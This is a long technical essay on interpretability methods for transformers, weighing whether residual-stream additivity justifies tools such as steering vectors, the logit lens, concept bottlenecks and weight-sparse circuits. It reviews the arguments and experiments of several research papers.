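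The proof doesn't quite establish this conclusion. It shows that $h_t = \lambda d_f + \eta$, where $\lambda$ is a number and $\eta$ contains everything else the token's vector represents. The vector is proportional to $d_f$ only if $\eta$ is zero. Saurez and colleagues say that $\eta$ is small when a token mainly expresses one feature, but that depends on the trained model, so they would need to measure it. One of their own methods first subtracts the average vector of all the country names to remove what the names have in common.

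A simple example shows that $\eta$ need not be small. Suppose every vector in a model has the form $a(1, 1) + b(0, 1)$, where $a$ is the strength of the France feature and $b$ is the strength of something unrelated. The only direction that recovers $a$ in every context is $(1, 0)$, because any other would also pick up some of $b$. But if the word "France" alone has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, its vector is $(1, 1)$, which is 45 degrees from $(1, 0)$. The token's vector therefore points in the wrong direction even though the feature is perfectly decodable. When features interfere with each other, the best direction for reading a feature can differ from the direction along which the model writes it.

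### Two experiments

Saurez and colleagues tested the first theorem by replacing the linear unembedding of a two-layer transformer with an MLP. If the linear unembedding forces features to be linear, removing it should allow other solutions. They trained the network to do division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. It got about 95% of new problems right, but a linear probe on the same hidden vectors got only about 20%. The result varied with the random starting point. In some runs, the network arranged the numbers in a circle and the probe succeeded too.

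This experiment is good evidence that the type of output layer affects whether the answer is linearly decodable. However, half of the result is true by definition, because if a network gets 95% right through a linear output layer, a linear readout can recover its answer. The experiment also concerns the final answer at the final layer. In the middle of an ordinary transformer, the residual stream still has to pass through nonlinear layers before it reaches the unembedding. A middle layer is therefore much like the network with the MLP output, where linear structure was possible but not necessary.

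The second experiment tested whether tokens give the directions of their features. For each attention head in Llama 3 8B, Saurez and colleagues compared the vector for a class name, such as "France", with the average vector for descriptions like "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In about 86–98% of heads, depending on the dataset, the name was more similar to descriptions of its own class than to those of other classes.

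This is a much weaker result than the theorem predicts. If the vectors were proportional, the similarity would be close to its maximum of 1. The test requires only that the right class beats the others, and about half the heads would pass by chance. A name and a description could also be somewhat similar just because they have related associations.

Saurez and colleagues also classified descriptions using the vectors for the class names, and reported the accuracy of the best head in each model. Llama 3 8B reached 84% on six classes of animals and 52% on six emotions. GPT-2 Small reached only 17% on the emotions, no better than guessing, but got 50% when it chose the emotion through its ordinary output. So at least some of the information reached the linear output layer, but the token directions didn't reveal it in any single head. The direction might still exist in the full residual stream,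 which this test didn't examine. But GPT-2 has the architecture that is supposed to guarantee the result, so the difference between the models has to come from something else, such as size or training.

### An explanation from training

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, attribute linear features to how models learn. They treat language as a set of yes-or-no concepts. The context "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines some of them, such as royalty, and leaves others open, such as gender. The value of gender then determines whether the next word is "king" or "queen". The network has a vector $f(x)$ for each context and a vector $g(y)$ for each word, and the word's logit is $f(x) \cdot g(y)$. They call a concept linear if changing it always moves the word's vector in the same direction, so that "king" minus "queen"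 is parallel to "man" minus "woman".

Their first theorem follows from the fact that the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Suppose the ratio of male to female words is the same in every context that leaves gender open, whatever the other concepts are. Then in all of those contexts

$$f(x) \cdot \big(g(\text{king}) - g(\text{queen})\big) = f(x) \cdot \big(g(\text{man}) - g(\text{woman})\big)$$

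The two differences must therefore agree in every direction that these contexts span.

Real language rarely meets this condition, so Jiang and colleagues add a result about gradient descent, the standard training method. When a context settles the gender, the wrong word should have a probability of zero. The network can't reach zero, but it gets closer as it pushes the two words' logits further apart. In a simplified version with the context vectors held fixed, they prove that gradient descent turns all the word differences toward the same direction. They also found linear representations when they trained on data simulated from their model, and they confirmed some of the model's predictions in Llama 2.

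Jiang and colleagues conclude that linear structure is "not specific to the choice of model architecture". The modular division experiment counts against a strong reading of this, because some of the trained networks had no linear structure once the output layer was an MLP. But the logit in Jiang and colleagues' model is $f(x) \cdot g(y)$, which is itself a linear readout, so their result depends on having a linear output layer, though not on how the network computes $f(x)$. Saurez and colleagues call the two explanations complementary, which seems right. Both explain linear structure in the vector passed to the unembedding, but neither shows that it must exist in the middle layers, where researchers also use probes and steering vectors.

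Linear features may also be less common than they seem, which would leave less for architecture to explain. *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, a blog post, collects evidence for linear features but also says that researchers may find them mainly because they miss other kinds. One reader responded with work on erasing concepts from a model's vectors, which found that the concepts also had nonlinear parts.

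### The residual stream as a bottleneck

The weaker view that the architecture makes a simple method more likely to work is easier to defend. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues for something like this in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. The review discusses research on the Jacobian lens, a tool for translating intermediate vectors into words.

Suppose a model answers $(3 + 4) \times 2$ without writing out any steps. The natural method is to compute 7 and then double it. Later layers get their input from the residual stream, so the 7 has to be somewhere in the stream after the layer that computes it. This inference does follow from the architecture, at least in models with ordinary residual addition. With Attention Residuals, later sublayers can read earlier outputs directly, so the current vector doesn't have to hold everything.

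Nanda then says that the model represents the 7 as a direction. This claim relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in their activations. Saurez and colleagues tried to derive this idea from the architecture, whereas Nanda treats it as a hypothesis.

Nanda then explains why the directions should be consistent. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the causal mask prevents the model from using the later words when it processes "Jordan". So it retrieves much of its stored information about him there, including basketball and Chicago, in case later words call for it. Many later computations might use "basketball", and the names of other players should lead to it too. One shared direction is efficient, much as a standard format lets different programs exchange data. He says a model could also work differently. If only one part of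 the network produces a concept and only one other part uses it, the two may use their own direction.

Elhage and colleagues drew a less hopeful conclusion from the same bottleneck. They calculated that in the middle of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers have about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and all of these neurons communicate through the stream. They expected such crowded vectors to be unusually hard to interpret. Researchers can use the bottleneck to decide where to look for intermediate results, but not to predict how easy those results will be to read.

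Nanda says he already suspected that models store intermediate results in this way, so he didn't need much evidence to be convinced. He still found the experiments more persuasive than the argument from first principles. In the ones that impressed him most, researchers changed an intermediate result inside the model, and the model's answer changed. For example, if the question asks for the capital of the country that makes champagne, the intermediate result is the country.

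## The view that a method must be justified by its results alone

John Hewitt, a computer scientist at Columbia University, goes further than Nanda and thinks researchers shouldn't defend a method by appealing to the architecture at all. In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, he responds to a claim he often hears, that tools such as the logit lens and steering vectors are valid because the residual stream is linear. He argues that the stream isn't linear in anything that gives us "significant leverage", and asks researchers to let the methods' empirical results "stand alone".

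Hewitt's note is undated, and his home page gives no date for it. He probably wrote it in 2024 or later, because it mentions that researchers have worked out the hidden size of proprietary models, which Carlini and colleagues did in 2024. It seems older than his second note on a related subject, *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (November 2026), which the home page lists among his new reads.

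People still make the claim Hewitt objects to. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, calls the additive structure "critical" for analysing models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says this structure "justifies the linear decomposition of the model's final output". This is correct in a narrow sense, because the final stream is a sum and the logits split into matching terms if we hold the divisor fixed. But Hewitt is asking what we can do with the sum.

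### Adding a vector partway through

Hewitt begins with additivity. Let the outputs of all the sublayers up to layer $\ell$ be the columns of a matrix $U$. Then

$$x^\ell = x^0 + U\mathbf{1}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of $2\ell$ ones. (Hewitt leaves out the embedding $x^0$, which doesn't affect his argument.) The stream is therefore linear in the sublayer outputs, with every weight equal to 1.

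Now suppose a researcher adds a vector $v$ to the stream after layer $q$, as in steering. It would be convenient if the stream at layer $\ell$ changed by $v$, or by some simple function of $v$. But the sublayers after $q$ now receive different inputs, so their outputs change too. If $u'_s$ is the new output of sublayer $s$, the new stream is

$$x'^{\,\ell} = x^\ell + v + \sum_{s=2q+1}^{2\ell} (u'_s - u_s)$$

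We can compute $x^\ell + v$ without running the model again, but not the last sum. Hewitt says the last sum is hard to predict because the MLPs and normalisation are nonlinear and because adding $v$ changes how attention draws on the other positions. He thinks the two nonlinearities matter most.

The toy stream from earlier shows the problem. If it starts at 1, sublayer A raises it to 3. Sublayer B adds only the amount by which its input exceeds 4, so it adds nothing and the final value is 3. Adding 1 after A raises the final value by 1. Adding 2 raises it by 3, because B then adds 1 as well. Doubling the added number triples its effect, even though additivity holds in both runs.

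*From Detection to Refusal* (2026), a paper on making models safer by rescaling some of their weights, makes the kind of inference that Hewitt warns against. It argues that because components add their outputs to a shared stream, any signal from a component "is preserved and propagated to all downstream layers". The signal does remain as a term in the sum, but a later sublayer can cancel it completely by adding the opposite vector.

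*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) measures how much attention and the MLPs each add to the residual stream in small language models. It checks that the two parts sum to the stream's change at each layer, finds a typical error of about one part in ten million, and concludes that its numbers are "trustworthy". The check is useful because it can catch errors in the code or the arithmetic, and it fails when the calculation uses lower precision. However, it only confirms that the researchers recorded the right vectors, and the model would pass regardless of how its later layers used those vectors.

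### A network without residual connections

Hewitt then argues that this kind of linearity has nothing to do with residual connections. In a plain network, each sublayer replaces the vector it receives instead of adding to it. We can still write the result as a weighted sum of all the sublayer outputs:

$$x^\ell = U\,(0, \dots, 0, 1)^\top$$

The last output has a weight of 1 and the others have a weight of 0. Hewitt writes that if a sum of this kind makes transformers deeply linear, then "all other neural network activation sequences are also deeply linear".

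This shows that being able to write a vector as a weighted sum means very little. But the weights differ between the two networks, and the difference matters. In the plain network, an early sublayer can affect the output only through the sublayers after it. In the residual network, its output also reaches the end directly. We can see this in the derivative of the final stream with respect to an earlier output $u_s$:

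$$\frac{\partial x^L}{\partial u_s} = I + (\text{the response of later sublayers})$$

The identity matrix $I$ is the direct path, and a plain network has no such term. Direct logit attribution would be useless in a plain network because it would attribute every prediction entirely to the last sublayer.

The direct path gives the effect that a component would have if every later sublayer kept producing the output it produced on the original run. In practice, those outputs change when the component changes. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, is built on the exact sum but warns that a component's term in that sum and the effect of ablating the component "are different quantities".

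*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that the separate effects of ablating individual heads can add up to far more than the effect of ablating them together. It studies a transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced by collisions in physics experiments. Ablating two first-layer heads together reduced the average logit difference, a measure of how strongly the model separates the classes, by 0.732. Ablating them one at a time gave reductions that sum to 2.244. At least one of the heads must therefore have caused a reduction of 1.122 or more by itself, which is larger than the reduction from ablating both.

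The paper describes the two heads as redundant, but redundancy alone wouldn't explain the result, because removing a second copy shouldn't repair the damage from removing the first. Perhaps later layers rely on a balance between the two heads. For other pairs, with the two heads in different layers, the effects of removing each head roughly added up. The heads' outputs add exactly in every case, so we can't use that fact to predict for which pairs the effects of removal will add up.

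Training could also cancel the direct path. If a sublayer outputs $F(x) - x$, then the stream after it is $x + F(x) - x = F(x)$, and the residual network behaves like a plain one. A Pre-LN sublayer could do this only approximately, because normalisation removes the length of $x$ from its input, but the design doesn't prevent a close approximation.

The layers of trained models don't seem to each rewrite the residual stream in their own code on a large scale. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, moved the outputs of MLP neurons to other layers and found that an output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. If every layer used its own code, a moved output should have lost its meaning. This is good evidence that the direct path is useful in the models they tested, since the experiment could have gone the other way.

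### Linear reads and linear writes

Hewitt rejects both the description of a transformer's sublayers as reading from the stream linearly and the description of them as writing to it linearly. People who accept that the transformer as a whole is nonlinear sometimes still describe its sublayers in these ways.

He points out that an MLP reads from the stream by multiplying its input by a matrix, but that a function that starts with a linear step is "no more linear for it". We would learn something from the matrix if it discarded part of the input, because changes to that part couldn't affect the MLP's output. But an MLP's input matrix usually has more rows than the stream has dimensions, so the MLP can respond to every direction.

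His point is weaker for attention heads, which he doesn't discuss here. Suppose the stream has 4,096 dimensions and a head's queries, keys and values have 128 each. The head's three matrices can then respond to at most 384 dimensions of the normalised stream. The other 3,712 or more can't affect that head, except through the divisor in the normalisation. This follows from the sizes of the matrices, whatever their weights. But a layer with 32 such heads may respond to all 4,096 dimensions.

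On writing, Hewitt says that it would be "mildly interesting" if an MLP's contribution were a weighted sum of fixed output vectors, one per neuron, but that normalisation prevents even this. Pre-LN models escape this objection, as we saw earlier. Written out neuron by neuron, and leaving aside a constant in some models, the contribution there is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(z) = \sum_j n_j\, w_j$$

Here $n_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, and $w_j$ is that neuron's column of the output matrix. *From Detection to Refusal* uses this fact correctly when it calls the column the vector that the neuron writes.

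Even in a Peri-LN model, Hewitt's objection costs less than he suggests. If the extra normalisation is RMSNorm, the contribution becomes

$$\frac{1}{r} \sum_j n_j\, (\gamma \odot w_j)$$

where $r$ is the root mean square of the original sum and $\gamma$ is a learned vector. Each neuron still writes along a fixed line. What we lose is the ability to work out how strongly it writes from its own activation, because $r$ depends on all the neurons.

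The fixed output vectors are useful to study. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" in two unrelated contexts, a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John, but the neuron's output vector shows what the two contexts have in common. The architecture guarantees that the neuron has a fixed output vector, but Shone and Dunlap needed an interpretability tool, the Jacobian lens, and experiments such as switching neurons off to find out what the vector represents in the model.

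Writing features into activations linearly also doesn't guarantee that they can be read linearly. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) treats linear writing and linear reading as separate claims. Suppose a model has $m$ possible features, of which at most $k$ are present at once, and stores them by adding one vector for each feature that is present. Known results imply that a number of dimensions proportional to $k \log(m/k)$ is enough to recover the features if the decoder can be nonlinear. A model could therefore build its activations entirely by addition and still store features that a linear probe would miss.

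### What Hewitt still accepts

Hewitt accepts one fact about linearity: the predictions are "log-linear" in the last layer. That is, the logarithms of the token probabilities are linear in the normalised final vector, apart from a constant that all tokens share. He says this fact explains the softmax bottleneck and makes it possible to find the hidden size of closed models.

Hewitt also accepts that adding vectors to the stream often changes a model's behaviour in sensible ways, and calls these results fascinating. He suggests that residual connections very likely make it easier for gradient descent to learn functions that use the additive flow of information, so additive interventions may work better than they otherwise would. This architectural explanation is a guess about what training tends to produce, and for Hewitt its value depends on whether someone can build a method that works,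 such as steering that does better than prompting or further training.

The same argument applies to the logit lens. We could know the lens was valid before testing it if the last layer were a linear function of the middle layers, but it isn't. Hewitt's argument therefore removes a reason to trust the lens, though the lens could still be accurate in a particular model.

Hewitt's second note challenges linear thinking more directly, with an experiment in which he trained one steering vector to produce four different behaviours at four different strengths. He again advises researchers to concentrate on strong evaluations. But his first note ends by asking for methods that we can "prove" or "show empirically" to generalise better, so a proof about how a method generalises would also count. He complains that additivity doesn't provide such a proof.

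### An older form of the view

Hewitt's demand resembles Jacovi and Goldberg's refusal to take inherent interpretability on trust. They were responding to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who prefers models designed to be interpretable over black boxes explained afterwards. They wanted the explanations from such models to be tested in the same way as any others, though they didn't deny that a model's design could make its explanations more faithful.

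Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to measure degrees of faithfulness makes the demand easier to meet. They thought it was unproductive to declare a method unfaithful whenever someone found a counterexample, as researchers had been doing. A method with known counterexamples might still be faithful enough for judging film reviews, for example, but not for answering questions.

On this view, a proof that the residual stream isn't linear in its earlier states is weaker evidence about a method's validity than it seems, because nearly every simple description of a transformer is false somewhere. Users need to know how large the error is on the inputs they care about. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) applies much the same standard to claims that models store features as directions. Such a claim should name the model, the location in it, the feature and the range of inputs it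 was tested on.

Which results count also depends on the claim. A steering vector meant to make a model more polite can be judged by whether the output is more polite and by any side effects. It is harder to say what would count for a logit lens, because nobody can check its output against what the model was "going to say" at layer 12. If the lens shows the correct answer, we may find that convincing only because we hoped to see it. Jacovi and Goldberg exclude correct answers from tests of faithfulness for this reason, since a method should explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes.

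Tests of a method's results also rely on assumptions. For example, researchers test a map of which words mattered by deleting the highest-ranked words and checking whether the prediction changes. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who use such maps assume, without necessarily endorsing the assumption, that the parts of the input contribute independently of each other. Parts aren't always independent. In the jet classifier, the effect of ablating one head is a misleading guide to the effect of ablating two. Results alone therefore never quite justify a method, because deciding what an experiment measures requires some view of how the network works.

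### Results that do not carry over

The best reply to Hewitt is that a result on one model and one task is of limited use unless we have some idea why the method worked. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues list cases where methods stopped working. After researchers edited a fact in a model, it gave the old fact when they rephrased the question. Steering vectors had the wrong strength on new kinds of input, and probes failed when the data changed. Joshi and colleagues accept that local success may be enough for exploration, but argue that people need to know why a method works and when it will stop working before they rely on it for safety.

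They make this argument against a proposal by Nanda and others to judge interpretability by performance on well-chosen practical tasks. Success on such a task is informative only if the task resembles the real goal in the ways that matter, and the score doesn't show whether it does. They say the researcher needs identifiability, which is evidence that rules out the other explanations of the same success.

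Suppose a team finds a direction for positive sentiment using film reviews in which every positive review is of a comedy and every negative one is of a horror film. Steering along the direction makes reviews more cheerful, but the direction might represent comedy, or a mixture of comedy and positive sentiment. Testing it on a thousand more reviews of the same kind wouldn't show which, but testing it on positive reviews of horror films and negative reviews of comedies would. A team with a theory of why the method works would know to look for those reviews. The theory has to be correct, though, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their own guarantees depend on assumptions that may not hold in deployment.

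Good results don't confirm the theory behind a method either. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla compared steering vectors for 950 concepts with the features that sparse autoencoders had learned for the same concepts, and almost never found the matching feature among a vector's top 20 features. The autoencoders could be at fault rather than the vectors, but the fact that a vector changes behaviour still doesn't prove that the model represents the concept in that direction.

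This reply shows that we need theory, but the theory in the film example concerns the data. Additivity would hold whether the direction represented sentiment or comedy. It also holds on every prompt, so it can't explain why a steering vector works on some prompts and fails on others. Within a single design, the identities used in architectural arguments usually don't help predict where a method will fail.

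Architectural facts are more useful for judging whether a method will carry over from one model design to another. Suppose a tool doubles a neuron's activation on the assumption that this also doubles the neuron's contribution to the stream. The assumption holds in every Pre-LN model but fails in a Peri-LN model. The equations show this immediately, while successful tests on Pre-LN models would never reveal it. The equations also show where in a network to expect trouble. When a researcher adds a vector after a late layer, the unknown sum in the formula for the changed stream has few terms, and after the last layer it has none. The simple prediction might therefore be more accurate near the end of the network, but this is only a hypothesis, since one late sublayer could respond more strongly than ten early ones.

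Predictions from a model's structure can fail even when the reasoning looks sound. Setting aside some details of normalisation, we could rotate the residual stream, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and leave the model's output unchanged. The stream's individual coordinates should therefore have no special meaning, but Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that they do in trained models. The researchers ruled out layer normalisation and rounding errors as causes. They tentatively attribute the effect to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales its updates separately for each coordinate. If they are right, a method that relies on individual coordinates could work on one model and fail on another that has the same architecture but was trained with a different algorithm.

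## The view that models should be built so that the claim becomes true

Cynthia Rudin, whose preference for interpretable models prompted Jacovi and Goldberg's warning, made her case in 2019 in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argued that an explanation added afterwards is a second, simpler model of the first. If it always matched the original, nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user can't tell which those are.

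Rudin also denied that interpretable models have to be less accurate, at least when each column of the data already means something. Many models often predict about equally well, so there is a good chance that one is simple. Her example predicts that a person will be arrested again within two years if they have more than three prior offences, if they are male and aged 18 to 20, or if they are aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences. Like a short decision tree, these three rules need no separate explanation, and they were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use.

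Nobody knows how to write a language model as a short list of rules. In their survey, Moshkovitz, Rudin and colleagues prefer interpretable models "when feasible" but say that large language models have no known interpretable version. Researchers who share Rudin's aim therefore settle for changing a model until one particular claim about it holds. Some add a layer of named concepts, some set most of the weights to zero, and others remove LayerNorm so that the last step becomes linear in the residual stream.

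### Concept bottlenecks and what leaks through them

Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020. Suppose a model identifies birds from photographs. An ordinary network goes straight from the pixels to the species. A concept bottleneck model first uses the photograph $x$ to compute a score for each of a list of named concepts, such as "striped wings" or "red beak". A second function then predicts the species $y$ from these scores alone:

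$$x \;\rightarrow\; c = \phi(x) \;\rightarrow\; y = \psi(c)$$

In the simplest version, $\psi$ is a weighted sum, so each concept contributes a definite amount to the result. Training requires photographs labelled with both concepts and species, and it penalises errors in either. A user can see which concepts counted towards a species, correct a wrong concept score and watch the prediction change.

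The design guarantees that two photographs with identical concept scores get the same prediction. It doesn't explain how the network got from the pixels to the scores, and it doesn't guarantee that a score contains only what its name describes. Suppose the network gives "striped wings" a score of 0.80 for striped sparrows and 0.99 for striped finches. Both scores correctly mean yes, but the second function can also use the difference to tell the species apart. Researchers call this concept leakage, and *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) was an early description of it. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of it as

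$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The predicted concept $\hat{C}_i$ reveals more about the label $Y$ than the true concept $C_i$ does.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrated leakage with artificial data in which the true concepts contain no information about the label. A model that used only the meaning of the concepts could do no better than guess, with an accuracy of about 0.5. Accuracy was high with ordinary concept scores, but it fell to near 0.5 when the researchers rounded each score to yes or no. Information took the same route through the concepts in both cases, so the extra accuracy must have come from something in the scores that the concept names don't describe.

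Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't make predictions worse. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that recognised men partly by storing the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) reports pairs of models that did about equally well on standard evaluations but leaked different amounts.

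A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as the average extra information about the label in each predicted concept, where zero means no leakage. The standard design scored 0.0523, and two variants scored 0.0982 and 0.1084. A fourth design scored only 0.0017, but it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so training put little pressure on it to encode extra label information in them. These figures come from one training run per design.

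### A language model with named concepts

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, brought this approach to a model with eight billion parameters, Steerling-8B. The team works at the company Guide Labs. Steerling-8B writes by filling in masked tokens, in blocks of 64. Between its last layer and the unembedding is a module that rewrites the final vector $h$ as

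$$\bar{h} = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = h - \sum_i k_i K_i - \sum_j u_j U_j$$

Here $k_i$ is the activation of named concept $i$, between 0 and 1, and $K_i$ is the concept's learned vector. An automated system labeled the training text with 33,732 named concepts. The $u_j$ and $U_j$ are the corresponding activations and vectors for 101,196 unnamed concepts, which the model learned without labels. If $w_y$ is the unembedding's row for token $y$, then named concept $i$ contributes $k_i K_i \cdot w_y$ to that token's logit. Computing this contribution is direct logit attribution, applied to concepts instead of sublayers.

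The contributions always add up to the logit, but only because $\varepsilon$ is whatever the concepts leave over. As Madsen and colleagues note, $\bar{h}$ equals $h$. The sum would be just as exact if every $K_i$ and $U_j$ were random. The module also isn't a true bottleneck, because any information can bypass the concepts through $\varepsilon$. Training discourages this by sometimes deleting $\varepsilon$ and by rewarding the unnamed concepts for capturing what the named ones miss. The team also tried removing $\varepsilon$ from a smaller model, but decided to keep it after accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage, was about 0.31 without it and 0.36 with it.

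Madsen and colleagues don't rest their case on the sum alone. They call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions:

- **Agreement:** the scores predict how much the output will change when someone intervenes, to within a stated tolerance.
- **Validity:** training has prepared the model for the kind of intervention in question.

For edits inside the module, agreement holds by construction. Raising $k_i$ by 0.1 changes the logit by exactly $0.1\, K_i \cdot w_y$, provided $\varepsilon$ keeps its old value, because recalculating $\varepsilon$ would cancel out the edit. The guarantee covers that token's logit, not what the model writes afterward.

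Steering is different because it adds $K_i$ to the stream in earlier layers, and the result has to pass through the rest of the network. Having a built-in direction for each concept was not enough to make steering reliable. At first, about a third of the concepts the team tried never became active, however strongly they added the vector. The team diagnosed a failure of validity, since training had never included such additions. They added four short training phases that did. In a comparison where this was the only difference, a combined score for expressing the concept and writing well rose from 1.088 to 1.189 out of 2.

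The case is weaker for the scores that show which input words mattered. Replacing a word with a mask is a valid intervention because the model sees masks throughout training. But the team computes these scores with integrated gradients, which follows a straight line from the mask's embedding to the word's. In training, each position holds either a mask or a word, never a blend, so the model was not trained on the points between the two embeddings, although the team describes them as states it was trained on. None of the paper's four interpretability metrics measures whether the scores predict what happens when someone masks a word.

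Madsen and colleagues add three conditions for a model to count as inherently interpretable. The concepts must be part of the computation, their names must be accurate, and together they must account for enough of the prediction. Leakage violates the condition on names. If a concept called "sports" also carries information about gender, its contribution to the logit is still correct, but its name is incomplete.

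The team tested the names in two ways. In a study of 34 concepts, people rated how well different names fitted the words typical of text labelled with each concept. The automated names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. This supports the labels in the training data, but it doesn't test what the trained model stores under them. To test the model itself, the team had a language model rate how well each name matched the tokens that the concept's vector promotes most. The average was 3.77 out of 5 before instruction training. This test would detect a vector that promotes the wrong words, but not extra information hidden in how active the concept is.

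The same test shows that the architecture does little to determine what a model's concept activations mean. In smaller models with identical designs, the rating reached about 3.7 when training replaced the model's own concept activations with the correct labels half the time throughout. When training phased this out, the rating leveled off near 2.6. Both groups performed the same on language tasks.

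Madsen and colleagues also report that the concepts account for 88% of the prediction, measured by the absolute size of the terms in the logit. This figure includes the unnamed concepts, so it doesn't measure how much of a prediction a person could read from the names.

How much the module reduces capability is uncertain. Steerling-8B trained on 1.35 trillion tokens and averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size averaged 57.8%, but they had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. After instruction training the gap was wider, at 33.6% against an average of 45.4% for five such models. These models differ in too many ways to isolate the module's effect. The team made a better comparison by training smaller models with and without the module, and concluded that it reduces capability by a small amount that stays the same with scale. But the largest of those runs used less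 than 1% of Steerling-8B's computation, so applying the conclusion to a model of that size is an extrapolation.

### Transformers with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) built in a different property, sparse weights. At OpenAI, they trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand stayed nonzero. Each neuron therefore has few connections, which makes them practical to trace. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls this a straightforward way to be sure that the interactions are sparse. Sparse weights don't guarantee that a neuron stands for anything a person would recognise.

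The team wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of nodes (neurons and other individual channels) that could do the task with every other node held at its average value. The resulting circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those from ordinary models that predicted text equally well. When the team instead removed only the circuit, performance on the task dropped sharply.

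They then spent about a day on each of three circuits, working out what the parts do. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records which type it is. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string.

The most convincing check involved a circuit that determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. The circuit seemed to measure nesting depth by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the text so far. If so, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets, while stray opening brackets in an earlier comment should raise the average and make it use too many. Both errors occurred in the full model, not just in the extracted circuit. The team derived these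 predictions from their explanation, and the model could easily have behaved differently.

The circuits' small size is much weaker evidence, because the search can assemble a small circuit for something the model doesn't do. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Jacob Drori repeated the work on simple English sentences, then gave the search algorithm the nonsense task of predicting "is" after a sentence with a male name and "when" after one with a female name. The algorithm found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10.

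Drori also found circuits that worked for the wrong reason. In sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him". He searched for circuits using only sentences where the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by predicting the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second person's. Many of the circuits failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, whereas the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81.

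Normalisation caused part of the problem. Removing nodes shrinks the residual stream, so the final LayerNorm magnifies what is left, and a few nodes can have an effect they wouldn't have in the full model. When Drori held LayerNorm's divisor at its original value, the circuits became much larger.

Drori set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their averages, which Drori thinks may give more faithful circuits. He blames the search, not the sparse training. His results don't undermine the bracket predictions, which Gao and colleagues confirmed on the full model. But they agree that their ablations are an imperfect test of faithfulness, and they checked only a few circuits by hand. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) has since tested single weights and found that many more of them can be explained in sparse models than in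 ordinary ones.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and the OpenAI team doesn't expect them ever to compete with the best models. The team hopes that ordinary models contain similar circuits, and there is some evidence for this, since the long-list trick also worked on ordinary models of similar ability. The team also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with linear maps to translate between the two. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. Finding a circuit in a sparse model doesn't guarantee that the ordinary model has it too, so any claim about the ordinary model's circuits needs experiments like these.

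## Whether a component's contribution can be read off the sum

Direct logit attribution has perhaps the strongest architectural argument of the tools for explaining a model without rebuilding it, because its numbers follow from the model's arithmetic alone. Researchers disagree about what those numbers mean.

### Splitting a logit into shares

Let $w_t$ be the unembedding's row for token $t$, and let $r$ be the root mean square of the final residual stream $x^L$. In a model with RMSNorm, the logit for $t$ is the dot product of $w_t$ with $\gamma \odot x^L / r$. Since $x^L$ is the embedding plus all the sublayer outputs $u_s$, the logit splits in the same way:

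$$\mathrm{logit}_t = \frac{(w_t \odot \gamma)\cdot x^0}{r} + \sum_{s=1}^{2L} \frac{(w_t \odot \gamma)\cdot u_s}{r}$$

Each term is one component's share of the logit. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) derives the split this way, with $r$ fixed at its value from the actual run. LayerNorm also subtracts a mean, which can be split among the components too, and adds a constant that belongs to no component. In a Pre-LN model, we can divide an attention share among the heads and an MLP share among the neurons.

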